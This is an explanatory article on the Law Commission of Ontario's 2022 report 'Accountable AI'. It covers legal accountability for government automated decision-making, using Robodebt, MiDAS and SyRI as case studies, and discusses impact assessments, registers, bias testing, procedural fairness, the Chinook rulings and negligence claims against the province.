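# The Law Commission of Ontario's 2022 report "Accountable AI"

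## Why the report was written and what it covers

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) released *Accountable AI* on 16 June 2022. The report covers how the law can hold government to account when ministries and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) or other software to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. Its 104 pages contain 19 recommendations, most of them addressed to the government of Ontario, Canada's most populous province. Susie Lindsay, counsel at the LCO, was the principal author. Her twelve-member advisory panel included academics, practising lawyers, a senior manager in the Ontario government, a general counsel from the federal Department of Justice and a lawyer from the Ontario Human Rights Commission. The LCO notes that the report's conclusions do not necessarily represent the panel's views.

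The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) is an independent law reform agency based at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto. It studies areas of law, consults the people they affect and publishes proposals for change. Its recommendations take effect only if a government, legislature or court adopts them.

*Accountable AI* came out of several years of work. The LCO's first major paper on the subject, published in October 2020, dealt with American criminal justice, where courts had adopted algorithms that score how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing. The second paper, *Regulating AI* (Thomas, Chochla and Lindsay, 2021), describes how reformers first welcomed these tools as a remedy for racist decision-making, and how support collapsed within a few years over racial bias, secrecy and poor data. *Regulating AI* also proposed a scheme of public registers, impact assessments, audits and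 independent oversight, which Lindsay and her colleagues carried into the 2022 report with few changes.

Between those two papers, in late 2020, the Law Commission of Ontario ran four workshops with the Ontario Digital Service, the office responsible for helping the provincial government develop AI. Officials from several ministries worked through a hypothetical system for deciding eligibility for social benefits, from its design to a legal challenge against it. Participants described pressure to meet ambitious deadlines with imperfect data and unclear legal rules. That may be one reason the later recommendations include practical guidance as well as legislation.

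### Terms and scope

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make or assist a decision about a person, whether or not the software learns from data. AI has no such settled meaning, and the executive summary of the LCO's 2022 report uses both terms without defining either. The working definition dates from 2021, when Thomas and colleagues used the two terms for "a broad range of technologies" and urged governments to define them just as broadly in law. One of their examples was the definition in Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took practical effect in April 2020 and binds most federal departments and agencies. That definition covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers", and it lists both rules-based systems and machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from patterns in data.

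Members of a New York City task force could not agree on a definition, and some feared that a wide one would cover spreadsheets and internet searches. Thomas and colleagues accepted that overbreadth was a real risk but thought it manageable. They worried more that a narrow definition would miss software that matches records from two databases or gives a person a score, because such software may seem only to inform the official who decides. Some of the most controversial government systems are of this kind.

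The 2022 report covers civil and administrative decisions, such as those on public benefits, child protection, education, immigration and regulatory compliance. The LCO left criminal justice to a separate project because most earlier analysis had focused on it or on particular technologies such as facial recognition.

### How automation changes a government decision

The Law Commission of Ontario lists speed and scale first among the ways AI changes government decisions. A caseworker who misreads a rule harms the people whose files she handles, but if a programmer writes the same misreading into software, it can quickly affect everyone in the program.

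Many of the report's concerns arise because an automated system needs its decision procedure written as code. A statute may leave officials to apply a word like "income" or "risk" to each case, but the system's designers have to define it in advance. They also have to choose which data to use and where to set a threshold. The public may never hear of these choices, and someone who is refused may be unable to find out which of them led to the refusal. The LCO calls this a "black box". It also warns that the data may carry bias from past practice into new decisions, and that the public may lose influence over policy that designers settle in code.

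Officials can lose discretion even with a "human in the loop", and the LCO points to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's output. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a book chapter mainly about Australian social services, recounts research by Jennifer Raso, a member of the LCO's advisory panel, on welfare software that Ontario introduced to curb supposed over-generosity. The software displaced caseworkers as legal decision-makers, but they regained much of their discretion through complicated workarounds. Such workarounds are a poor safeguard for applicants, who have no right to them and probably do not know they exist.

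The LCO does not oppose AI, which it thinks could make decisions more consistent and reduce backlogs, but it thinks the outcome depends on choices governments and courts have yet to make. In a passage quoted in Law Times' *Law Commission of Ontario releases report on artificial intelligence use*, it calls for accountability measures that respond to "the unique features of AI decision-making". However, the failures it cites show that few of the features it lists are unique to AI in the narrow sense.

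### Robodebt, MiDAS and SyRI

Robodebt was an automated debt recovery scheme that Australia's federal government ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, explains how it worked. The responsible department took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights in a given period. It then compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight while receiving benefits. If the two differed, the person had to explain why, and anyone who did not supply enough information owed a debt.

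Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and spent the next half-year on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the whole year gives A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

In the executive summary, the LCO states that Australia's government "lost a US $1.7B class action lawsuit", but the court record does not support this. According to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), the Commonwealth had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. The figure is therefore in Australian dollars, and it is the amount the government demanded, not damages it had to pay. The Commonwealth had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people, and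 it promised to refund that money and withdraw the debts. It settled the case rather than losing at trial. It admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging, consented to declarations that they were invalid, and agreed to pay a further A$112 million, including legal costs, without admitting liability.

That settlement no longer stands. Lawyers for the class appealed in September 2024, after a royal commission had uncovered new evidence (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). In 2021 the court had seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and had preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up". On 23 June 2026 Beach set aside the earlier orders and allowed the claimants to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires officials to have known they were acting unlawfully or to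 have been recklessly indifferent to whether they were. He approved A$475 million in new compensation, plus capped legal and administrative costs that bring the total to A$548.5 million. The New Daily (2026) puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements, so it seems to include about A$1 billion that the Commonwealth demanded but never collected.

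MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, searched for fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits. Between 2013 and 2015 it compared claimants' records with employers' records and issued many findings of fraud without human review. A later state review found that about 93 percent of some 22,000 fully automated findings were wrong. Fraser and Stardust (2025), in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, name two of the lawsuits that followed, *Zynda v. Zimmer* and *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. In 2019 a federal appeals court let due process claims against state officials proceed in *Cahoo*. In October 2022, four months after the LCO published its report, Michigan agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a separate class action.

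The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) linked personal data from different public bodies and flagged people whom officials might investigate for benefit or tax fraud, but it did not itself impose debts. Civil society groups sued to stop it, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because outsiders could not check how the risk model worked. The case produced no award comparable to the Australian or American settlements.

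The Law Commission of Ontario describes all three systems as "AI that scanned huge amounts of government data". Robodebt used no machine learning, and its central step was a division. MiDAS applied rules that programmers had written in advance. SyRI is harder to classify because the Dutch state denied that the system learned from data but would not disclose the model, so the court could not verify the denial. The LCO's description is accurate only under the wide definition from 2021. *The Automated Welfare State* also uses a wide definition, treating ADM as a subset of AI, but the chapter attributes Robodebt to failures of governance, design, ethics and legality rather than to automation itself.

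The three cases are good evidence for a wide definition of AI, because a statute confined to machine learning would not have covered Robodebt, but they are weaker evidence about the dangers of systems that learn. Anyone who knew Robodebt's averaging formula could see why it would go wrong for people with irregular earnings, and the Commonwealth had legal advice that it could not rely on the formula to assert a debt. Robodebt's victims needed a lawful rule and a notice clear enough for them to correct the sum. The same chapter contrasts Australia with a Swedish student welfare program, where case officers explained income discrepancies and gave people an immediate chance to correct them.

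### Ontario's policy in 2021 and 2022

Ontario had no binding rules on government AI when the LCO was writing, and the federal Directive did not apply to the provinces. The province was still developing its policy. In May 2021 it opened a consultation on a Trustworthy AI Framework for its own use of AI, with three commitments: "No AI in secret", "AI use Ontarians can trust" and "AI that serves all Ontarians". It also published two drafts that the LCO calls the Alpha documents, one on principles for ethical use and the other on guidelines for transparency. The LCO responded within weeks with a submission, *Ontario’s Trustworthy AI Framework* (2021).

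In September 2021 the province announced a plan to put the Alpha documents into operation and to improve its inventory of AI and algorithms. The "Beta principles" followed in January 2022. Under these principles, data-driven technologies should respect "the rule of law, human rights, civil liberties, and democratic values" throughout their life cycle.

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) praised these steps but found the legal status, scope, transparency and enforceability of the commitments unsettled. A statement of principle gives someone who has lost a benefit little to rely on in court, and a ministry that ignores it faces no definite penalty. The LCO therefore wanted the framework set out in legislation and regulations, and high-risk systems held back until it was in place. It also asked for rules that would cover municipalities, provincial agencies, tribunals and courts. Ontario introduced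 its first bill on public sector AI, Bill 194, in 2024.

### Why regulation and individual challenges need each other

The LCO's central claim is that general regulation and individual legal challenges depend on each other. Regulation typically sets duties for the bodies that run AI systems but gives affected people no right to contest a particular result. Lawsuits let people do this, but they are expensive and technically demanding, and the LCO fears that only the best-resourced litigants could bring many of them. It also does not believe that individual cases can resolve systemic problems.

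Robodebt is a good example of the second half of this argument. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual appeals, but the Commonwealth kept using it. *The Automated Welfare State* estimates that external tribunals corrected only 0.05 percent of robodebts. Fraser and Stardust credit the class action with achieving what tribunal rulings, press coverage, an ombudsman's report and a Senate committee had not. But the class action began more than four years after the scheme, and the 2021 settlement created no binding precedent. The Federal Court of Australia also thought it unlikely that anyone could have brought the case without a law firm that agreed to be paid only if it won.

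The evidence for the other half, that regulation fails where people cannot sue, is less direct because Australia had no dedicated AI rules. But officials there kept acting without authority under its social security statute until they faced a class action, and an AI statute could fail in the same way.

The 19 recommendations cover both sides of the argument. The first two groups overlap, because recommendations 2 and 10 are both to give the Trustworthy AI Framework a basis in legislation.

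| Group | Numbers | What the LCO asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | 1–9 | A legislated framework before any high-risk deployment; rules and support for municipalities, agencies, courts and tribunals; a separate framework for criminal justice; performance measures, expert advice and public participation |
| AI regulation | 10–11 | The contents of the legislation, including registers, impact assessments, bias testing, audits, remedies and independent oversight |
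| Human rights | 12 | A provincial human rights strategy for government AI, with guidance on which uses to prohibit |
| Administrative law | 13–14 | A provincial directive on automated decisions, and joint work by government, lawyers, judges and technologists on evidence, reasons and appeals |
| Civil procedure, evidence and other issues | 15–19 | Monitoring of court rules, evidence law and AI use in the justice system; no government immunity from negligence claims over AI; training for judges, tribunal members, lawyers and administrators |

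## Disclosure, impact assessment and oversight before a system is used

Most of the first twelve recommendations concern what a government should do before it relies on a system. Suppose that Ontario's social services ministry wants software to find benefit recipients it has overpaid. The software compares each recipient's reported earnings with employers' payroll records, uses patterns from past investigations and produces a score from 0 to 100. A clerk reads every file that scores above 70 and decides whether to demand repayment.

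### The hold on high-risk systems and the case for a statute

If this software were "high-risk", recommendation 1 would bar the ministry from using it until Ontario had adopted its Trustworthy AI Framework. The recommendations do not define that term. The ministry could argue that the software is not high-risk because clerks make every decision and the score only sorts their files. Recipients could reply that Robodebt and MiDAS began with the same kind of comparison, and that a wrong demand could cost someone a month's rent. Nobody would have clear authority to settle the argument before the framework existed, so the ministry would probably decide for itself.

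A year earlier, Thomas and colleagues had criticised a European Commission proposal because it sorted systems into only two classes, high-risk and low-risk, using vague criteria. They preferred a scale with several levels. A hold on deployment needs a cut-off, which the LCO could have set by naming a level on such a scale.

The LCO argues that government directives, like statements of principle, are no substitute for legislation. Thomas and colleagues consider directives better than statements of principle, but the penalties for ignoring a directive are internal to government. They think only a statute gives the public accountability that matches the rights at stake.

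"Accountable AI" recommends a "mixed model" in which legislation sets only the main duties, such as disclosure, impact assessment and audit. Regulations or directives would add rules for particular ministries, agencies or courts, and under these, standards and good practice would cover matters such as data collection and procurement. For the benefits software, the statute would require an assessment, a directive might list what a clerk has to check before acting on a score, and a technical standard might explain how to test payroll data for errors. Officials could then update the details as technology changes. But the statute alone would give recipients very little protection, and the recommendations set no deadline for the regulations, directives and standards.

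Some duties would apply to every system, whatever its risk. Thomas and colleagues endorsed the list of such duties already in the federal Directive. Among other things, it required departments to test a system for unintended bias before launch, check the quality of its data, consult government lawyers, monitor its results and tell people how to challenge a decision. Under duties like these, the ministry would have to test its software even if it had understated the risk.

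Municipalities deliver much of Ontario's social assistance, so a framework that covers only ministries could miss a city that bought the same software. The Law Commission of Ontario wants the province to give municipalities and local agencies tools and standards as well as rules. Public participation also matters, because Thomas and colleagues argue that the communities a system affects may spot some risks better than academics or regulators. For example, a recipient who works irregular shifts might know that her employer records wages in the month it pays them rather than the month she earns them, a difference the software could flag as hidden income.

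### What a public register would contain

An AI register is a public list of the AI systems a government uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki jointly developed the best-known model, and by March 2021 Ontario had a catalogue of eight tools. Thomas and colleagues reproduce its entry for a COVID-19 screening questionnaire at courthouses, which lists the tool's purpose, reach, potential effects and underlying web software. They called the catalogue a good start but wanted disclosure to be mandatory. Lindsay and Thomas (2025) later added in *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment Backgrounder* that governments may fail to disclose systems even after promising to.

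Recipients could learn from an entry like the courthouse one that the benefits software exists, but not why it flagged them. The Law Commission of Ontario therefore also wants disclosure of "a broad range of data, tools and processes". Thomas and colleagues had listed what such disclosure could include for systems with significant effects. The second column below applies their list to the invented software.

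| What the government would disclose | In the benefits example |
|---|---|
| Training data | Files from past overpayment investigations |
| Design and testing policies and criteria | The error rate the ministry decided to accept before launch |
| Factors and their weights | How much a payroll mismatch counts compared with a recent change of address |
| Thresholds, and the data behind the labels for scores | Why a clerk sees files above 70 rather than above 60 |
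| Outcome data used for validation | Overpayments that clerks later confirmed or ruled out |
| What the system forecasts, and for what period | Whether a high score means an error last year or a risk of fraud next year |
| Evaluation criteria and results | The share of flagged people who owed nothing |

Several of these items would be hard to publish. If a private company built the software, it might claim the weights as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court refused to order disclosure of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, although a judge had relied on it in part when sentencing a man to six years in prison. Thomas and colleagues argue that trade secrets should not limit public accountability, and that governments should use procurement rules to make sure their systems meet legal requirements. Procurement rules are a good answer for new contracts,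 because the ministry can refuse to buy from a company that insists on secrecy, but they help much less with software already in use.

Privacy is a harder problem because the training data consist of people's benefit files. For higher-impact systems, the federal Directive allowed either a description of the training data or a link to anonymised data that were already public. The Law Commission of Ontario warns that removing details that identify people (de-identification) may have limited effect. Publishing a description of the files and the error rates for different groups would give outsiders much of what they need without exposing anyone.

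Many officials also fear that people will game a system once they know how it works, and are wary of releasing source code. If the ministry announced that it ignored payroll differences below $200 a month, some recipients might under-report their earnings by $199. But this does not justify secrecy about error rates, which would not help anyone avoid detection. The ministry could publish the error rates and show the exact thresholds only to an independent reviewer. The recommendations do not specify who would decide what stays secret, and without a rule on this, the ministry or its supplier would have an interest in a wide exception.

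### Impact assessment on the federal model

An impact assessment is a structured review of a system's risks, and its result determines which safeguards apply. The LCO wanted Ontario to make these assessments mandatory, detailed and public, and its main Canadian model was the federal Directive. According to Thomas and colleagues, the assistant deputy minister in charge of a program had to complete a questionnaire of about 60 questions before a system was used. The questions included whether the people affected were especially vulnerable, how long the effects would last, who had collected the data and whether staff could override the system. The answers produced an impact level from I to IV, and the department had to publish the final version of the assessment.

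| Level in 2022 | Likely effect of the decision | Peer review | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | Not required | Software could make it |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | Software could make it |
| III | High; lasting and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person had to make it |
| IV | Very high; permanent | At least two experts | A person had to make it |

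Requirements for staff training and for explaining decisions also became stricter at higher levels. At levels III and IV, departments had to publish a plain-language account of how the system worked, with the results of any reviews or audits.

The benefits software's level would therefore depend on the ministry's answers. If the ministry called a wrong demand for repayment a moderate harm because it could refund the money, the software might come out at level II. The ministry could then let the software issue demands without a clerk. If the ministry also counted the rent that a family might miss while waiting for the refund, level III, which requires a person to decide, would be more likely. Under the federal model, the official who gives these answers also runs the program that would use the software. Thomas and colleagues saw that such an official might understate the risk and relied on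 publication to guard against this, but publication helps only if an outsider reads the assessment and can get it corrected.

They admired the Directive but found serious gaps in it. It covered administrative decisions about clients, which appeared to leave out policy decisions and criminal justice tools, and it expressly exempted national security. It committed departments to the principles of administrative law but did not explicitly mention the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms or human rights statutes. A peer reviewer could be another government employee. The Directive also gave individuals no rights they could enforce. The federal government's own *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* identified other weaknesses. The Directive dealt with bias in data but not bias from the model itself, and departments did not have to publish their peer reviews.

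Thomas and colleagues wanted assessments to fill some of these gaps. Each would explain which statutory purpose the system served, how it complied with the Charter and human rights law, how a person could challenge a decision, and how the public had taken part in its design.

Unlike the federal model, Recommendation 11 would have assessments identify prohibited systems as well as high-risk ones. A federal department could use even a level IV system if it met the conditions. The Law Commission of Ontario raises the possibility of "no-go" zones, where the risk to human rights is so great that governments should not use AI at all. It recommends guidance on what these zones should be but does not choose any itself. Thomas and colleagues had mentioned facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates, and noted that San Francisco and Boston had banned their city agencies from using facial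 recognition. They did not list welfare fraud detection, but the Dutch judgment against SyRI suggests that governments should not use some versions of it, at least where outsiders cannot check the model.

### Bias testing, audits and oversight

The best-known criticism of government AI is that biased records lead to biased decisions, or "bias in, bias out". Suppose the ministry serves two districts with 5,000 recipients each and has overpaid 5 percent of the people in both. Its investigators checked 2,000 randomly chosen files in the first district and only 500 in the second, so they found 100 overpayments in the first and 25 in the second. If the software treats every unchecked file as correct, it will calculate an overpayment rate of 2 percent for the first district and 0.5 percent for the second. People in the first district will then get higher scores, so clerks will check their files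 more often and add the overpayments they find to the training data. If many of those people are Black or Indigenous, the result may be racial discrimination even though nobody entered race as a factor.

The Law Commission of Ontario reports that many critics think this argument proves that governments should never use such tools in their decisions, while others value algorithms for their potential to reveal discrimination. The invented records also support this second view. Dividing the number of overpayments found by the number of files checked gives 5 percent in both districts, and shows that investigators had searched one of them four times as heavily. No single case file would show this, and an analyst can calculate it only if the ministry has recorded which files it checked. The value of an algorithm for exposing bias therefore depends heavily on data standards and disclosure.

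The LCO concludes that Ontario's human rights framework is insufficient where government relies on AI for decisions. Human rights law already applies to those decisions, so the main problems seem to be proof and guidance. A person who suspects discrimination may be unable to show how an opaque system treated her group. Officials also need to know how to measure bias and how a system should accommodate someone with a disability. In Recommendation 12, the LCO asks the government, the Ontario Human Rights Commission, technologists, human rights experts and community members to work on these questions together, but the recommendation does not answer them. Some answers will be contentious. For example, software can flag two groups at the same rate and still make more mistakes about one of them.

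Tests before launch cannot catch every problem, so recommendation 11 also calls for audits and independent oversight. Thomas and colleagues wanted independent evaluators to include data scientists, lawyers and members of the communities most affected. They also supported oversight of government AI as a whole, citing the New Zealand Law Foundation's argument that individuals lack the "wide-angle" view needed to judge a system's effects on a population. For example, a recipient in the first district cannot see the difference between the districts from her own letter.

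They were unsure which institution should do this work, given the existing roles of privacy and human rights commissions. The 2022 recommendations do not specify the institution or whether it could stop a system. The second omission is serious because Robodebt continued despite repeated tribunal rulings, and an auditor that could only publish findings might have achieved little more. Thomas and colleagues had described a stronger model in the original version of a Washington State bill, which required agencies to get approval from the state's chief privacy officer before deploying a system.

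### The human rights assessment of 2024

The Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission have since produced one item in recommendation 12, the *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* (2024). It is a questionnaire for any public or private organisation that plans to design, introduce or rely on an AI system. It focuses on Ontario law, but organisations elsewhere in Canada can use it. Organisations should complete it when they develop the idea for a system, before they make the system available to outsiders, within 90 days of a material change and once a year after that. According to the Law Commission of Ontario's *Project Overview*, the two commissions are revising the questionnaire after consultations.

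Part A begins with the system's purpose, the people it could harm and the alternatives to it, then sets out a test for high risk. Question 5 is whether the system makes a decision or provides information that may influence one. The next four questions cover whether it operates in an area of human rights law, uses biometric tools, tracks behaviour, or can influence or predict behaviour on a large scale. The system "may be at high risk" if the answer is yes to question 5 and to at least one of the next four. A system can also be at high risk because it is likely to affect a historically disadvantaged group.

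The benefits software easily meets this test because its score influences a clerk's decision and the areas covered include fraud detection in government services. The ministry would next examine whether the software treats people differently on grounds such as race, age or disability. This step should reveal the imbalance between the two districts. The ministry would then need a legal justification for any difference, and the Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission warn that such justifications are rare. Next, it would check whether the software accommodates children and people with disabilities. The answers place a system in one of six categories, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains. Part B covers ways to reduce the problems, such as better data, clearer explanations and audits.

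This gives "high risk" a usable but very wide definition. Read literally, it would also cover Ontario's courthouse COVID questionnaire, because the questionnaire advised people whether to enter a court and court services are among the areas covered. If Ontario applied the same test to recommendation 1, it would have to hold back almost every system that helps officials make decisions about people. The test makes more sense for deciding which systems to examine closely than for deciding which to stop.

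No law requires anyone to use the questionnaire. Lindsay and Thomas think a completely voluntary assessment is not enough, and they want federal and provincial law to require one while leaving its form flexible. They also acknowledge that an organisation may treat the exercise as box-ticking or use it to legitimise a decision it has already made, that the answers go out of date as a system changes, and that the questions deal only with bias and discrimination. The ministry could therefore complete them without asking whether it should collect so much payroll data at all. The assessment has no pass mark and leads to no licence, and completing it does not protect an organisation from liability. This seems right, because a certificate issued before launch could not account for how the software later affected people.

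For high-risk systems, Lindsay and Thomas want someone outside the organisation to review the system or at least the assessment. They also want some government oversight, since private reviewers may lack independence. Public bodies would have to post at least a summary of the assessment on a public register, whereas in 2021 the LCO wanted the assessments themselves to be available there. Some of the people the LCO consulted, mainly from the private sector, worried that compulsory disclosure would discourage organisations from doing an assessment. That concern is reasonable while assessments are voluntary. If the law required them, a ministry could not avoid disclosure by skipping the assessment, though it might still word its answers more cautiously.

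## Due process and lawsuits after a decision is made

Suppose the benefits software flags the shift worker whose employer records wages in the month it pays them. She reported $600 under March, when she earned it, but the payroll record shows it under April, and the software gives her file a score of 82. A clerk reads the file and sends her a letter demanding $600. Recommendations 13 to 19 concern what she can do about the demand.

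Her quickest remedy is the ordinary appeal process, which isn't specific to AI. People on social assistance in Ontario can usually ask for an internal review and then appeal to the Social Benefits Tribunal, which hears evidence and can replace the decision with its own. A pay stub showing when she worked would probably be enough. But she has to prove that the demand is wrong, and if the letter mentions only "unreported income", she may not realise that the dispute is about dates. Winning would cancel only her own debt, and the software would keep flagging other people whose employers pay them the same way.

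### Procedural fairness and the letter

Procedural fairness is the duty to give a person affected by a decision notice, a chance to be heard, an impartial decision-maker and, often, reasons. The leading Canadian case, *Baker v. Canada* (1999), involved a Jamaican woman who faced deportation and had four Canadian-born children. Immigration officials refused to let her apply for permanent residence from inside Canada. The Supreme Court held that the duty depends on circumstances such as the decision's importance to the person, and that some decisions require written reasons. It accepted a junior officer's notes as the reasons in her case but set aside the refusal, partly because the notes gave an impression of bias.

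Since $600 is a lot of money to someone on social assistance, the recipient has a strong claim to notice and a chance to reply. It is less clear what the notice must contain. In recommendation 13, the Law Commission of Ontario asks whether people need to know only that the government used an AI system, or also what data it relied on, how it weighted that data and whether a human took part. A letter that said only that software was used would be useless to her. If it showed the payroll figure for April beside the figure she reported, she could answer at once, and the ministry would not have to reveal the software's weights. Notice is harder to give when a score is based on patterns from past investigations, such as a recent move combined with a new job. She cannot deny that she moved, so she would have to argue that moving is poor evidence of dishonesty, and for that she needs to know how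 the software used it.

The Supreme Court could see the bias in *Baker* because an officer had written it down, but nobody can tell from the number 82 how the software treats people like her. In *When AI starts making administrative decisions*, the Toronto law firm Torkin Manes asks whether the right to reasons requires a human tribunal member to write them, how far a tribunal may delegate its decisions to AI, and whether courts will examine a system's biases. The firm considers most of these questions unresolved.

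### Reasonableness review and the clerk's reasons

Courts review the substance of most administrative decisions for reasonableness, a standard the Supreme Court restated in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). The judge starts from the official's reasons and asks whether they are coherent and whether the result fits the facts and the law, not what she would have decided herself. Review is stricter in some appeals. Ontario's social assistance statutes, for example, allow an appeal from the tribunal to a court on a question of law, which the court decides for itself.

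If the clerk had written that "payroll data and risk indicators show unreported income", a judge could have checked the payroll data but not the risk indicators, and might have set the decision aside for that reason. But the clerk could easily avoid this by citing only the payroll record. The decision would then look entirely human, even if the clerk disbelieved the recipient because of the score of 82.

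In recommendation 14, the LCO asks, "Who is to be held to the standard of reasonableness?" Escott (2025), in *Duty to give AI reasons*, answers that it should be the person who uses the tool, and that officials may not rely on an AI system's analysis unless they can understand and explain it. This is a sensible legal rule because it stops officials from blaming the software, but a busy clerk could still accept the system's score and find reasons for it afterwards.

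### The Federal Court's rulings on Chinook

The LCO predicted that without guidance, courts and tribunals would have to work through complex legal and technical issues case by case. The closest test so far involves Chinook, software that condenses immigration applicants' information for the officers who decide their cases. According to HR Insider, the federal immigration department maintains that Chinook "does not utilize artificial intelligence".

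In *Haghshenas* (2023), an officer in Ankara had refused a work permit, doubting that the applicant would leave Canada at the end of his stay. According to CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, the applicant argued that the decision rested on AI, namely Chinook. The Federal Court called the use of AI irrelevant because an officer had made the decision and judicial review concerns its fairness and reasonableness. Holding otherwise "would elevate process over substance", the court said in a passage quoted in CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence*.

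That argument works for reasonableness but is much weaker for fairness, which is about process. If Ontario's courts followed it, the recipient could win when the clerk's reasons were poor, whatever the software had done. She would be unlikely to win by arguing that the software had singled her out or influenced the clerk.

In *Mehrara* (2024), applicants for a study permit and a visa objected to the lack of information about Chinook's role. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a post about the ruling on the blog Administrative Law Matters, says such applicants are entitled to know "not much at all". The applicants still won because the officer's reasons were inadequate, according to the IBA's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. The article also describes a more promising argument, that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the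 officer a truncated view of the application, but an applicant needs evidence of this. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes a woman who lost because she had only speculation, and no "clear evidence", about how Chinook had affected her case.

It is hard to see where she could have found such evidence. The Federal Court of Appeal normally considers only the material that the original decision-maker had, and Ontario's courts follow a similar rule. Courts make an exception for evidence of procedural unfairness, but the ministry would hold most of that evidence and might not have to disclose it. *Fair process* (2025), a study of automated decision-making in Canadian immigration, argues that failing to understand process harms both fairness and reasonableness review. It recommends adding procedural protections to the immigration statute, with the aim of "getting it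 right the first time".

The LCO's prediction was therefore half right. Judges have proceeded case by case, but they have mostly avoided the technical issues. The rulings do not bind Ontario's courts, and rulings about a tool that summarises files are weak evidence of how judges would treat one that scores people. For now, a visible error in the reasons is the safest ground for a challenge, because a judge can find that it undermined the decision without knowing whether AI caused it. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that a Federal Court judge found such an error had undermined the adjudicator's decision.

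### A directive made largely of questions

Recommendation 13 is that Ontario adopt its own version of the federal Directive. Recommendation 14 is that the government consider the harder issues together with community legal clinics, private lawyers, academics, judges, tribunals and technologists. Both recommendations consist largely of questions rather than rules, with seven questions in recommendation 13 and nine in recommendation 14. These include how to keep a human in the loop while guarding against automation bias, whether "explainability" models show how a system reached its result, and how to make appeals meaningful.

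Ontario could have answered some of these questions immediately by copying the federal Directive, which already set requirements for explaining decisions. It could also have ordered every ministry to include the disputed figures in its repayment letters. But the courts decide what counts as a reasonable decision, so a directive cannot settle that question, and judges in a joint group could hardly commit to an answer before hearing a case.

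Some scholars doubt that adjustments of this kind would be enough. The LCO cites Danielle Citron, an American law professor who is sceptical that courts can realistically review complex AI systems and has called for a new "technological due process". Citron and Ryan Calo argue that agencies that automate "throw away expertise and discretion with both hands". Teresa Scassa, a member of the LCO's advisory panel, adds that the reasons for creating administrative bodies are quite different from the reasons for automating them. That difference matters because in *Vavilov* the Supreme Court justified deference mainly by the legislature's choice of who should decide. This justification is much weaker if a supplier's model in effect makes the decision. The LCO thinks it is too early to say whether Canadian administrative law will need new foundations, but it expects transparency, participation, impartiality,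 fairness and reasons to remain central.

### The right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that American proposals, which concentrate on governing systems in advance, should also give individuals a separate legal right to challenge AI decisions, as due process lets them challenge other government decisions. The European Union's data protection law already gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. Kaminski and Urban show that the form of such a right depends on whether the law sets precise rules or broad standards, and whether it guarantees only a procedure or also substantive rights. In the benefits example, a precise procedural rule might require a second clerk to review the decision within 30 days. A substantive right might entitle the person to have the demand cancelled if the software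 had relied on unrepresentative data.

The LCO decided in 2022 not to recommend a right of this kind. It saw too many unresolved legal, technical and operational issues and considered regulation, human rights and administrative law more urgent, though it thought the idea deserved further study. That was defensible for government decisions, because people can already challenge them before a tribunal and in court. A new right would add more where no such route exists, as when a private lender turns someone down. But the Chinook rulings weaken this defence, since they suggest that people can contest a decision under existing law and still learn little about the tool behind it.

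Two years later, the Law Commission of Ontario's *Bill 194 Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector* (2024) proposed amendments to the bill. One draft clause would have required public bodies to notify people subject to a decision "made or aided by" an AI system, "including notice of their right to contest it". This is probably not a change in the LCO's position, because the clause presupposes a right to contest rather than creating one. None of the draft amendments specifies who would hear a challenge, on what grounds or with what remedy, and "it" could mean the decision or the use of AI. On the narrowest reading, public bodies would only have to tell people about the appeals they already have.

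The LCO had become more insistent, objecting that the bill guaranteed no process for challenging decisions, although the province's own Trustworthy AI Framework had promised one. The draft clause would also require notice too early, before a public body deployed the system, when the ministry could not yet know whom the software would flag.

### Suing the province

An appeal could cancel the $600 debt, but it would not compensate the recipient if she had already lost her apartment because the ministry deducted the money. She would probably have to sue in negligence, which would require proving that the ministry owed her a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable ministry would have been, and that this caused her loss. Canadian courts are also reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, so her claim would be difficult even if the government had no special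 protection.

Governments have some immunity from negligence lawsuits. In *Nelson (City) v. Marchi* (2021), a city crew cleared snow from street parking spaces and left a snowbank along the kerb, and a woman injured her leg crossing it. The city argued that its snow-clearing decisions were policy and therefore immune. The Supreme Court disagreed. It protects "core policy" decisions because judges should not second-guess how governments weigh social and economic priorities, but governments can be liable for carelessness in operational decisions. To tell the two apart, courts consider how senior the decision-maker was, how much deliberation took place, what budget choices were involved and whether the decision was based on objective criteria.

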